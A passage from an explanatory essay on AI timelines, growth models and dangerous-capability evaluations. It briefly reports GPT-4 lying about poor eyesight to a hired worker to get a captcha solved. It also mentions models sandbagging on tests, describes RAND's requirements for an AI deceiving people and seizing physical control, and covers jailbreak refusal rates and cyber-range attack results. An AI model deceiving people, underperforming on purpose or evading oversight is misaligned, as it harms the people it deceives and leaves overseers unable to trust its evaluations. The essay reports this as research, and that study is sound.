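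According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy target, and researchers had already made the obvious gains on it, while the most advanced models had more room to improve. That explains the error, but it also makes any single figure less reliable, including the new figure of 200 per cent, which describes only the tasks on which researchers compare language models. Some of that gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and data written to teach programming would do little to improve a robot's grip. Cotra's second reason for caution could therefore still hold for physical skills, even though she was wrong about progress overall.

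### Do the anchors measure anything?

Yudkowsky rejects the whole method. He doubts that any of the anchors is much use for estimating how much computation an engineer needs, and he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but several people could in 1920, and a chart of engine power would not have shown why.

Alexander replies that no such break has occurred. Performance has continued to rise fairly predictably with effective compute, and he considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change to count. A defender of Yudkowsky could fairly answer that these models changed how developers turn computation into ability, since developers can now use more of it while the model works on a problem. However, Cotra described something close to this in 2020, when she suggested training models on short steps of reasoning and chaining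 the steps together.

Yudkowsky did better on the date itself. He argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so Cotra's median was too late either way. Her model instead assumed that if the true requirement exceeded even the evolution anchor, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

The anchors range from 10^28 to 10^41, which also makes their average look suspicious. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, so a model with only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same date. He partly counts this in the method's favour, but it also means the other five anchors add little support. The average of these doubtful numbers is no more reliable than the medium-horizon anchor, which depends on a horizon length that Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty.

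METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, whereas Cotra's horizon length measures how long a model must wait for feedback during training. Alexander thinks METR's results have already ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models now complete tasks that take people hours, but this confuses the two measures. Cotra listed several ways in which short training tasks might produce skill at longer ones. If models can complete long tasks after training mostly on short ones, that is evidence for the anchors that require less training compute.

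The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computation, would continue. If it did, computers would eventually become powerful enough for any requirement, however absurd. Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions and that this one still had to work out *when* computers would meet the requirement. Nostalgebraist also complained that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single study of image classifiers, which turned out to be the weak point.

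Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that the method can set limits on the date without picking one. The errors affect these limits less than they affect the median. Cotra gave a 90 per cent chance that as much computation as evolution used would be enough, and she could not see how anyone would defend a figure below 50 per cent. A sceptic who puts AGI centuries away has to explain why that much computation would not be enough, or why nobody will ever be able to afford it.

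### Equal computation with different experience

One possible explanation is that models lack experience of moving and sensing. These estimates don't rule this out. Carlsmith's figures assume the right software, and when Cotra estimates the chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, she supposes that developers have the data and training environments they need. Her formula includes the number and length of the examples a model must learn from, but not their content. An advocate of embodiment could therefore accept every number in the table and still expect a model trained on text to fail.

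Cotra's own comparison with animals shows that similar amounts of computation can produce quite different abilities, depending on what is learned. She estimated that the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, but it could not have found food in a garden, as bees and mice can.

Comparing a model with the whole brain may overstate how much computation intellectual work requires. A child's brain uses much of its computation for seeing, balancing and handling things, the kind of experience behind LeCun's data comparison. A system that only proves theorems or writes programs doesn't need to do these things, but FLOP counts can't establish whether it could reason as flexibly as a person without that experience.

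The evolution anchor also leaves out the bodies that nervous systems controlled and the world those bodies moved through, which an advocate of embodiment would consider essential. It counts the computation in nervous systems, but a developer who wanted to repeat evolution in software would have to simulate the bodies and the world too. Cotra expects an environment to take much less computation to run than the model inside it. That is true of a board game or a program that checks proofs, but it is much less certain for a world of cloth, mud and soft tissue, where a faithful simulation could raise the requirement by many orders of magnitude.

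Real robots avoid the computation needed for simulation, but they learn in real time, so faster chips would not help them gather experience sooner. If a robot model needed as many human lifetimes of experience as GPT-3 or AlphaStar did, 10,000 robots working day and night would take nearly four months to gather 100 lifetimes and 32 years to gather 10,000. Cotra was more hopeful about short, repetitive factory jobs such as painting, glueing and tying knots. She thought that these might need little computation to learn, and that engineers could do part of the training in simulation, as OpenAI did for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube.

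A shortage of physical experience would therefore affect Cotra's two routes to transformative AI differently. It could delay for years a model meant to replace workers across the economy. A model that does the hardest parts of science and engineering could leave much of the laboratory work to people, and would need robots only if people could no longer keep up.

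## Economic growth models

A machine that can think but cannot handle objects might transform an economy, or it might have little effect because people would still have to do the physical work. Economic growth models can help show which is more likely. Some extrapolate from past growth to estimate the year it might take off, while others predict what would happen if machines could do people's work, without estimating when that will be possible.

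Both kinds concern explosive growth. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines this as annual growth of more than 30 per cent in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. GWP now grows by about 3 per cent a year. According to Open Philanthropy, Cotra's compute-based dates are for AI that would raise GWP growth to about 20 to 30 per cent a year.

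### A date from 12,000 years of output

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period, the economy tended to grow faster as it became larger. The line that fits his data has roughly the form

Y = c / (2047 − t)^1.8

where Y is GWP, t is the year and c is a constant. (The exponent follows from values that Roodman gives for the line.) As t approaches 2047, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and output becomes infinite. The line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

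A smooth line leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman also built a model with random shocks and ran it 10,000 times from 2019. The model's median year for output to become infinite is 2047, and the 95 per cent confidence range for that median is plus or minus 16 years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) gives the same median.

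Roodman takes the model's projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable and that something the model leaves out will eventually matter. He does not expect output to become infinite. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the projected explosion turned into a collapse.

The 16-year range shows how precisely the data fix the median, not the spread of possible dates, and it doesn't allow for the model having the wrong form. There are reasons to suspect it does. When Roodman started the model in 10,000 BCE, its median date for the explosion was 1527. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the model's simulations from earlier data, so the industrial revolution looks like a break with the past. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. The formula above implies growth of 6.4 per cent in 2019 and 8.6 per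 cent in 2026, two to three times the actual rate.

The ancient data are also weak. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion, which he gets by multiplying 4 million people by $400, an estimate of what each person needs to survive. The historians who supplied his population figures called their own treatment of early periods hypothetical. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, note that researchers, including Ben Garfinkel, dispute both the reliability of such data and how well a gradual acceleration fits them. If the early figures are largely guesses, they can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or stayed slow for long periods and jumped with farming and then industry. If it moved in jumps, another might come at any time or never, and 2047 has no special significance.

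Economic theory offers an explanation for why growth accelerated and why the acceleration ended. For most of history, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer produced more workers. Davidson notes that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Machines that could do people's work would restore this feedback, because an economy could use its output to build more of them. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another growth explosion, but his date isn't based on any information about AI, so it is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

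### When capital can do the work of labour

Economists often describe production with the equation

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where K is capital (buildings, machines and computers), L is labour and A is technology, meaning how much the economy gets out of the other two. A typical value of α is 0.3. Doubling capital alone then multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, because the same number of workers has to use twice as many machines. Adding capital therefore brings less and less benefit unless technology or the workforce also grows.

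Suppose that machines can do everything workers do, and that a fixed share of capital serves as machine workers. Once these far outnumber people, labour is proportional to capital, so L = bK for some constant b. Substituting this into the equation gives

Y = A·K^α·(bK)^(1−α) = b^(1−α)·A·K

The two exponents on K add up to one, so output is now proportional to A·K. Doubling capital doubles output, and the benefit of adding capital no longer shrinks.

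This changes what better technology does. If the economy invests a share s of its output and capital wears out at a rate δ, capital grows each year by

g = s·b^(1−α)·A − δ

For example, suppose that each dollar of capital produces a third of a dollar of output a year, the economy invests a quarter of its output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out annually. Capital then grows by 3.3 per cent a year. If technology doubles, it grows by 11.7 per cent, and if technology quadruples, by 28.3 per cent. Each improvement in technology raises this economy's growth rate permanently, so continuing improvements make growth accelerate. In an economy that depends on human labour, a single improvement raises output once and growth then returns to its old rate.

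Better technology also requires new ideas, which become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth still accelerates as long as λ/φ + β > 1. The first term measures how much research effort achieves despite the growing difficulty, and β measures the returns to adding machines (if β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output). One estimate of λ/φ for the US economy is 0.32, so β need only exceed 0.68. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already shown that automating research could raise growth, or even make it explode under certain conditions, but that growth could stay limited if some essential tasks are hard to improve.

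All of this follows from assuming that machines can do everything workers do. That assumption goes well beyond most definitions of AGI and is close to full automation of labour, which the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 expected in 2098.

### The cost of giving machine workers bodies

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how cheap machine workers would have to be to produce growth above 30 per cent with no improvement in technology at all:

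c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of building one machine worker and s is again the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate c from the price of computing hardware in 2023 and Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest 20 per cent of its output, which Western countries have often done.

The $15,000 covers computation but not a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot system, such as one for spot welding, costs about $100,000, but they leave this cost out because they cannot predict how far it would fall. The table adds the robot's cost to their formula.

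| Machine workers that need a $100,000 robot | Average cost per worker | Share of output the economy must invest |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | 20% |
| One in ten | $25,000 | 29% |
| Half | $65,000 | 56% |
| All | $115,000 | 83% |

No country could invest 83 per cent of its output for long, so at today's prices the need for robot bodies could prevent this kind of explosive growth. But mass production would make robots cheaper, and a robot that works day and night might replace several people. However, a welding robot can't do most manual jobs, and nobody knows what a robot that could do them would cost.

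The cost of computation is just as uncertain. If the brain performs 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's plausible range, each machine worker costs $150,000, not including a body, and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Erdil and Besiroglu expect falling hardware prices to solve this problem within 10 or 20 years.

### If machines can only do the thinking

An economy in which machines do the cognitive work and people do the physical work needs a different equation. The simplest version gives the two kinds of work equal weight:

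Y = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where C is cognitive work, P is physical work and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Let C, P and Y all start at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the equation becomes

Y = 2CP / (C + P)

Y cannot exceed 2P however large C becomes, so unlimited cognitive work only doubles output. Similarly, a building firm with unlimited free architects would have better designs and less waste, but could still build only as fast as its bricklayers worked. If σ is 2, however, Y grows without limit as C increases.

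| Cognitive work, compared with today | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

This is the best economic argument that bodies matter. It assumes only that most of what people want to buy takes a body to provide, so it works even if intelligence doesn't require one.

The argument depends heavily on σ. When σ is below 1, the ceiling in this example is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's output. A study that Erdil and Besiroglu cite finds a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. At the low end, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 76 per cent, and at the high end about a hundredfold. But that range describes how easily machines replace workers, which may differ from how easily thinking replaces physical effort. Better planning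 can sometimes save a great deal of physical work, for example by preventing a builder from laying the same foundation twice, but it can't replace the work of laying it once.

The example also holds the amount of physical work fixed, although office workers who lost their jobs to AI could take physical jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this and find that if machines supply unlimited work on all but a fraction f of tasks, and people spread evenly across the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). With half of tasks left and σ at 0.5, output rises fourfold instead of twofold, because twice as many people now do the physical work. With a tenth left, it rises a hundredfold. Much of this gain would take years, because office workers would need time to learn physical trades.

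The effect of the smaller gains on annual growth also depends on how long they take. A doubling of output adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth if it takes ten years, but only about 1.4 if it takes fifty.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a growth model in which such bottlenecks slow the effects of automation. A commentary on it, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies slow growth in human labour as the main constraint. It objects that the model treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within each task, whereas machines may make people more productive at the tasks that hold up growth. For example, an electrician could point a phone at an unfamiliar fuse box and receive correct instructions. If many physical jobs work this way, AI could relieve the bottleneck without a body.

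People who expect explosive growth often give a more ambitious answer, that superintelligent AI would design robots as capable as people. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes this as part of the usual story. The expectation is reasonable if design is what holds robots back, but less convincing if the main obstacles are movement data and factories, which take time to produce however good the design is.

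The bottleneck argument is about economic output, however, so it doesn't show that AI without a body would be safe. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could do harm without raising GDP.

### Acemoglu's forecast and the GATE model

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously, mainly because they assume different amounts of automation. The economist Daron Acemoglu, the best-known sceptic, expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to US GDP over ten years, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). In his 2024 paper, he estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

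Acemoglu's method adds up the savings on the tasks that AI affects. For example, if AI cut costs by 14 per cent on tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.7 per cent, or 0.07 percentage points a year over a decade. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports his main finding as being that most of the tasks exposed to AI were of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. It also cites Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who based their estimates on the tasks that GPT-4 could perform with supporting software and arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times as much.

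Acemoglu's figure is a forecast of the near-term adoption he considered realistic, so it doesn't conflict with the claim that machines able to do all work would cause explosive growth. The figure also depends on what AI could do reliably when he wrote, which has changed a great deal since.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment in computing power leads to automation, automation to growth, and growth to more investment. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. Below a threshold, the share of automated tasks stays at its present level. Above it, the share rises by the same amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, until it reaches 100 per cent. The model treats tasks as complements, with ρ set at −0.65 (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.61), so the tasks not yet automated limit how much automating the others raises output.

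Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, were surprised by how little this holds back growth. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula helps explain why. If machines do unlimited work on 30 per cent of tasks and people concentrate on the other 70 per cent, the effective supply of labour rises about two and a half times. Potlogea and Ho then changed the model to make investors uncertain, reduce the incentive to fund research, and prevent workers from changing tasks. Growth still reached 12 per cent when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks.

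The model's short-term predictions are much less believable. It forecasts growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for this gap, including that the world invests too little and that the model is wrong in ways investors can see.

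GATE may be wrong about physical work. It assumes that AI without a body can replace human labour perfectly in every task, though Epoch AI concedes that in practice AI would probably need equipment such as robots. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), says that separating manual from cognitive tasks would probably matter a great deal, because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. The model's developers left the distinction out partly because nobody has good measurements of how much physical tasks are worth or how robot production would work. The model also ignores the cost of data, which they say could be especially high for tasks that require a body.

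GATE can't settle whether AI's lack of a body would prevent explosive growth, because it assumes that this isn't an obstacle. It does show that growth could accelerate sharply while people still do many tasks. Those could include physical tasks, provided that enough people were available to do them.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast US growth. Each group's median forecast for growth around 2030 was 2.4 or 2.5 per cent a year, compared with a recent five-year average of 2.4 per cent.

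They also asked what would happen under a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, AI can shorten years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. The table groups the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". Each figure is a median forecast of average annual growth over the five years before the date shown.

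| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6 per cent. The 2050 forecasts are more useful here, because most of the growth counted in the 2030 forecasts would happen before AI reached the abilities described.

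These results contradict the growth models, since even the AI experts' median of 5.3 per cent is far below 30 per cent. They are also a problem for the embodiment argument. The scenario includes capable robots, so a lack of bodies can't be the reason the forecasts are low. Economists gave slow adoption, an ageing population, government policy and possible shortages of infrastructure as reasons their all-things-considered forecasts stayed close to past growth. These obstacles could also hold back growth in the rapid scenario, which described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it.

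Robots that can "assist" in any factory may still be unable to replace every worker, so respondents could accept the scenario without accepting the assumption behind the A·K equation. Respondents were also unsure, and under rapid progress the economists' median estimates of the 10th and 90th percentiles for 2050 were 1 and 7 per cent. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mostly from different views of capable AI's effect on the economy, and less from disagreement about how fast AI would improve.

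The sample is small because only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, although adjusting for experience and location made little difference.

Researchers who build growth models give explosive growth a much higher probability. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30 per cent chance if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Both estimates apply equations to conditions that no economy has experienced, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against much confidence in theirs for that reason. The economists may be making the opposite mistake by relying on the effects of earlier technologies that could not replace workers in general.

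### Growth figures and interest rates

Economic growth shows no sign of an explosion so far. Average US growth of 2.4 per cent is ordinary, and Karger and colleagues describe the evidence so far on AI's economic effects as mixed. This counts against models that predict growth should already be rapid, including GATE with its default settings. It has little bearing on what would happen if machines could do all work, because they can't yet.

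Interest rates could give earlier evidence, because they depend on what people expect. People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. In the standard theory of saving, the interest rate after inflation is

r = β + η·g

where g is the expected growth of consumption, β measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they become richer. With β at 1 per cent and η at 1, expected growth of 2.5 per cent gives an interest rate of 3.5 per cent, and expected growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. Expecting extinction would also raise interest rates, since people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see.

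Inflation-protected government bonds in rich countries pay far less than 31 per cent, so investors as a group are not confident that explosive growth is about to begin. Bond returns are much weaker evidence against the view that explosive growth is merely possible. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance of it during the life of a 30-year bond, and would be so rich in that case that the bond's final payment would be worth nothing to them. The bond's price would fall by 10 per cent, which raises its annual return by only about 0.35 percentage points. Even a 50 per cent chance would add only 2.3 points. Changes of that size are hard to separate from the effects of government debt or an ageing population.

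Investors may also expect the gains to go mostly to other people, or may not have thought about the question. GATE can't currently help interpret interest rates, because a single planner makes every investment decision in the model, so there are no market prices. The *GATE* paper suggests adding markets, partly so that researchers could check the model against prices before any automation happens.

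### Whether AI research sustains its own acceleration

AI research may be the first part of the economy where machines can do most of the work, since it takes place largely on computers. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes two opposing effects of each AI improvement, which makes the next one harder to find but also produces a better AI researcher.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the second force wins. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

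ε₁ + ε₂·ε₃ > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 per cent change in another.

- ε₁ is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate at which researchers find further improvements. Estimates for AI software put it below 1, because ideas become harder to find.
- ε₂ is the effect of more capable AI on that rate.
- ε₃ is the effect of better algorithms on how capable AI is.

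For example, if ε₁ is 0.6, ε₂ is 0.6 and ε₃ is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful for research and ε₂ rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how close AI companies are to this point. They calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, although they think the gain has been rising.

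The estimate of 9 per cent may be too high. The index rises by about 15 points a year, so a gain of 9 per cent per point would multiply research productivity by 3.6 every year. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them are unreliable, and one test suggests that it contributes much less to some kinds of research. The Decoder reports that METR asked six AI models to speed up a small language model's training, which people had already made 33 times faster. Each model could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. People had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain.

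Two of the economists who wrote the study call its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The study's result is also compatible with METR's later finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. AI can cause much of a speed-up while the total stays below 1, as long as companies keep adding computing power. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review. If that growth stopped, progress could slow even if AI did much of the research.

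Software can improve without a body, but adding computing power takes people and machines to build chips, data centres and power stations. The pace of AI research will depend partly on this construction if researchers need ever more computing power for their experiments, but not if they can find better algorithms with the computers they already have.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might become much better at improving AI without becoming equally good at other valuable work. Such a system could speed up its own development for years before it had much effect on GDP, so growth figures would show little early sign of it.

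## Dangerous abilities measured in current systems

An AI system could become dangerous long before it could do most jobs. Sceptics deny this in the fourth step of their objection, where they claim that existential risk arises only with general intelligence. Researchers can test part of that claim now by measuring whether today's models have the abilities that a catastrophe would require.

### A few strong abilities and other people's hands

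A model that finds software flaws faster than defenders can repair them could break into the networks of banks, hospitals and power companies without a body. A model that can give accurate advice on virology could help people with a laboratory make a dangerous virus. Either model could be dangerous without being good at unrelated tasks such as management, poetry or driving.

Some steps in a large attack do require physical work. Häggström, who argues that an AI without robots can use people instead, lists some early cases of manipulation by models. In one, GPT-4 had to get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Persuading someone to do a one-minute job is far from recruiting them into a plot, but many of the steps in a plot look like ordinary paid work to the person doing them.

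The argument is stronger when a person supplies the motive. A terrorist with a capable model needs it only for the skills he lacks, and contributes the planning, judgement and physical work himself. The general intelligence behind the attack is then the terrorist's, so the fourth step could be literally true and still give no reassurance about narrow systems. But few people want to kill everybody, and anyone who did would face the same physical obstacles as a machine.

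### What extinction would require

Three researchers at RAND examined those obstacles in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

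The team expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, because people are too numerous and dispersed to target and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

The team found pandemics harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attacker would have to kill 99.99995 per cent of 8 billion people to leave only 4,000. The team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably be almost 100 per cent lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to reach them by other means.

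Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the planet uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the RAND team considered this a true extinction threat and a possible counterexample to its hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

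According to the study, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The second and fourth requirements give the embodiment argument its best support so far. The team concluded that an AI could act physically only with human help or with generally capable robots. If a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, perhaps before the AI had killed the remaining survivors. This obstacle would shrink as robots became more common. According to another RAND publication, a software update might one day give a hostile AI control of millions of robots, though existing safety practices for such machines could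 reduce the danger.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND asked the wrong question, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population. An AI that gained control of humanity in this way could take its time over whatever it did next.

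This is a fair criticism of a study that counts only extinction, since permanent loss of control is also an existential catastrophe. But the comparison leaves out the German army, which was already in the Netherlands when the bombs fell. An AI would need soldiers, robots or hired people to control a population that had surrendered. The Observatory's argument is also about a future AI much smarter than its opponents, so it doesn't show that a narrow system could take control.

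RAND's four requirements partly support the fourth step. An AI that could hide a vast industrial programme for years and then run power stations by itself would count as general under most definitions. The step is much weaker for catastrophes that a person starts with a model's help, or that stop short of extinction. RAND notes that the survivors of a collapse would be less able to withstand the next disaster.

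### How a harmless test stands in for a dangerous act

Researchers test dangerous abilities indirectly, since they can't let a model attack a real power grid. They begin with a threat scenario, such as a criminal gang that wants to shut down a hospital's computers but has no expert hackers. They then work out which ability the gang lacks and build a proxy task, a safe exercise that requires the same ability. Finally, they set a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must take extra precautions.

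OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are needed, so the company itself judges what is sufficient.

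A proxy can exaggerate the danger by leaving out the guards, accidents and delays that would defeat a real attack. It can also understate what a model can do if the testers give the model poor tools or too little time. Häggström also mentions sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its real ability. A model's failure on a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, particularly if the model can tell that it is being tested.

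### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The model starts with a computer connected to the network but no valid account, and is given only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems.

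GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardened cyber range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which may refer to its fastest run. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

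AISI and the press coverage give many reasons to treat the result with caution. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. No human defenders watched the network, one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The company was also unusual in being small and using no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

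Most of these points suggest that a real attack would be harder, but others suggest it would be easier. Real networks contain old, forgotten systems that Zero Energy lacked, and Haigh thinks the simulated company may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve them.

### The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

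OpenAI had by then reached a similar conclusion about the first of these models. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level, and at first said only that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra met the threshold.

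The evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led exercises, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

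These are real programs, so the evidence is stronger in one respect than evidence from a simulated company. But the designation extrapolates to "many" critical systems from a few hard cases involving one browser and one operating system. OpenAI made the measurements itself and could gain some prestige from announcing a uniquely powerful model, though the designation also brought delays and limits on access. AISI's later result, from a different kind of test, makes OpenAI's judgement more credible.

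A model's abilities with its safeguards off also differ from what the public can get it to do. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt were independent and there were no other defences, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past Astra within eight attempts. OpenAI therefore adds separate programs that monitor requests and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

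### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so a system without a body should do best at it. Making a virus, by contrast, requires steady hands, sterile technique and weeks of lab work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help beginners do it.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions attempting five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a laboratory virus as a safe stand-in. The researchers gave them equipment and goals but no instructions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google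 DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The people judging the results did not know who had used a model.

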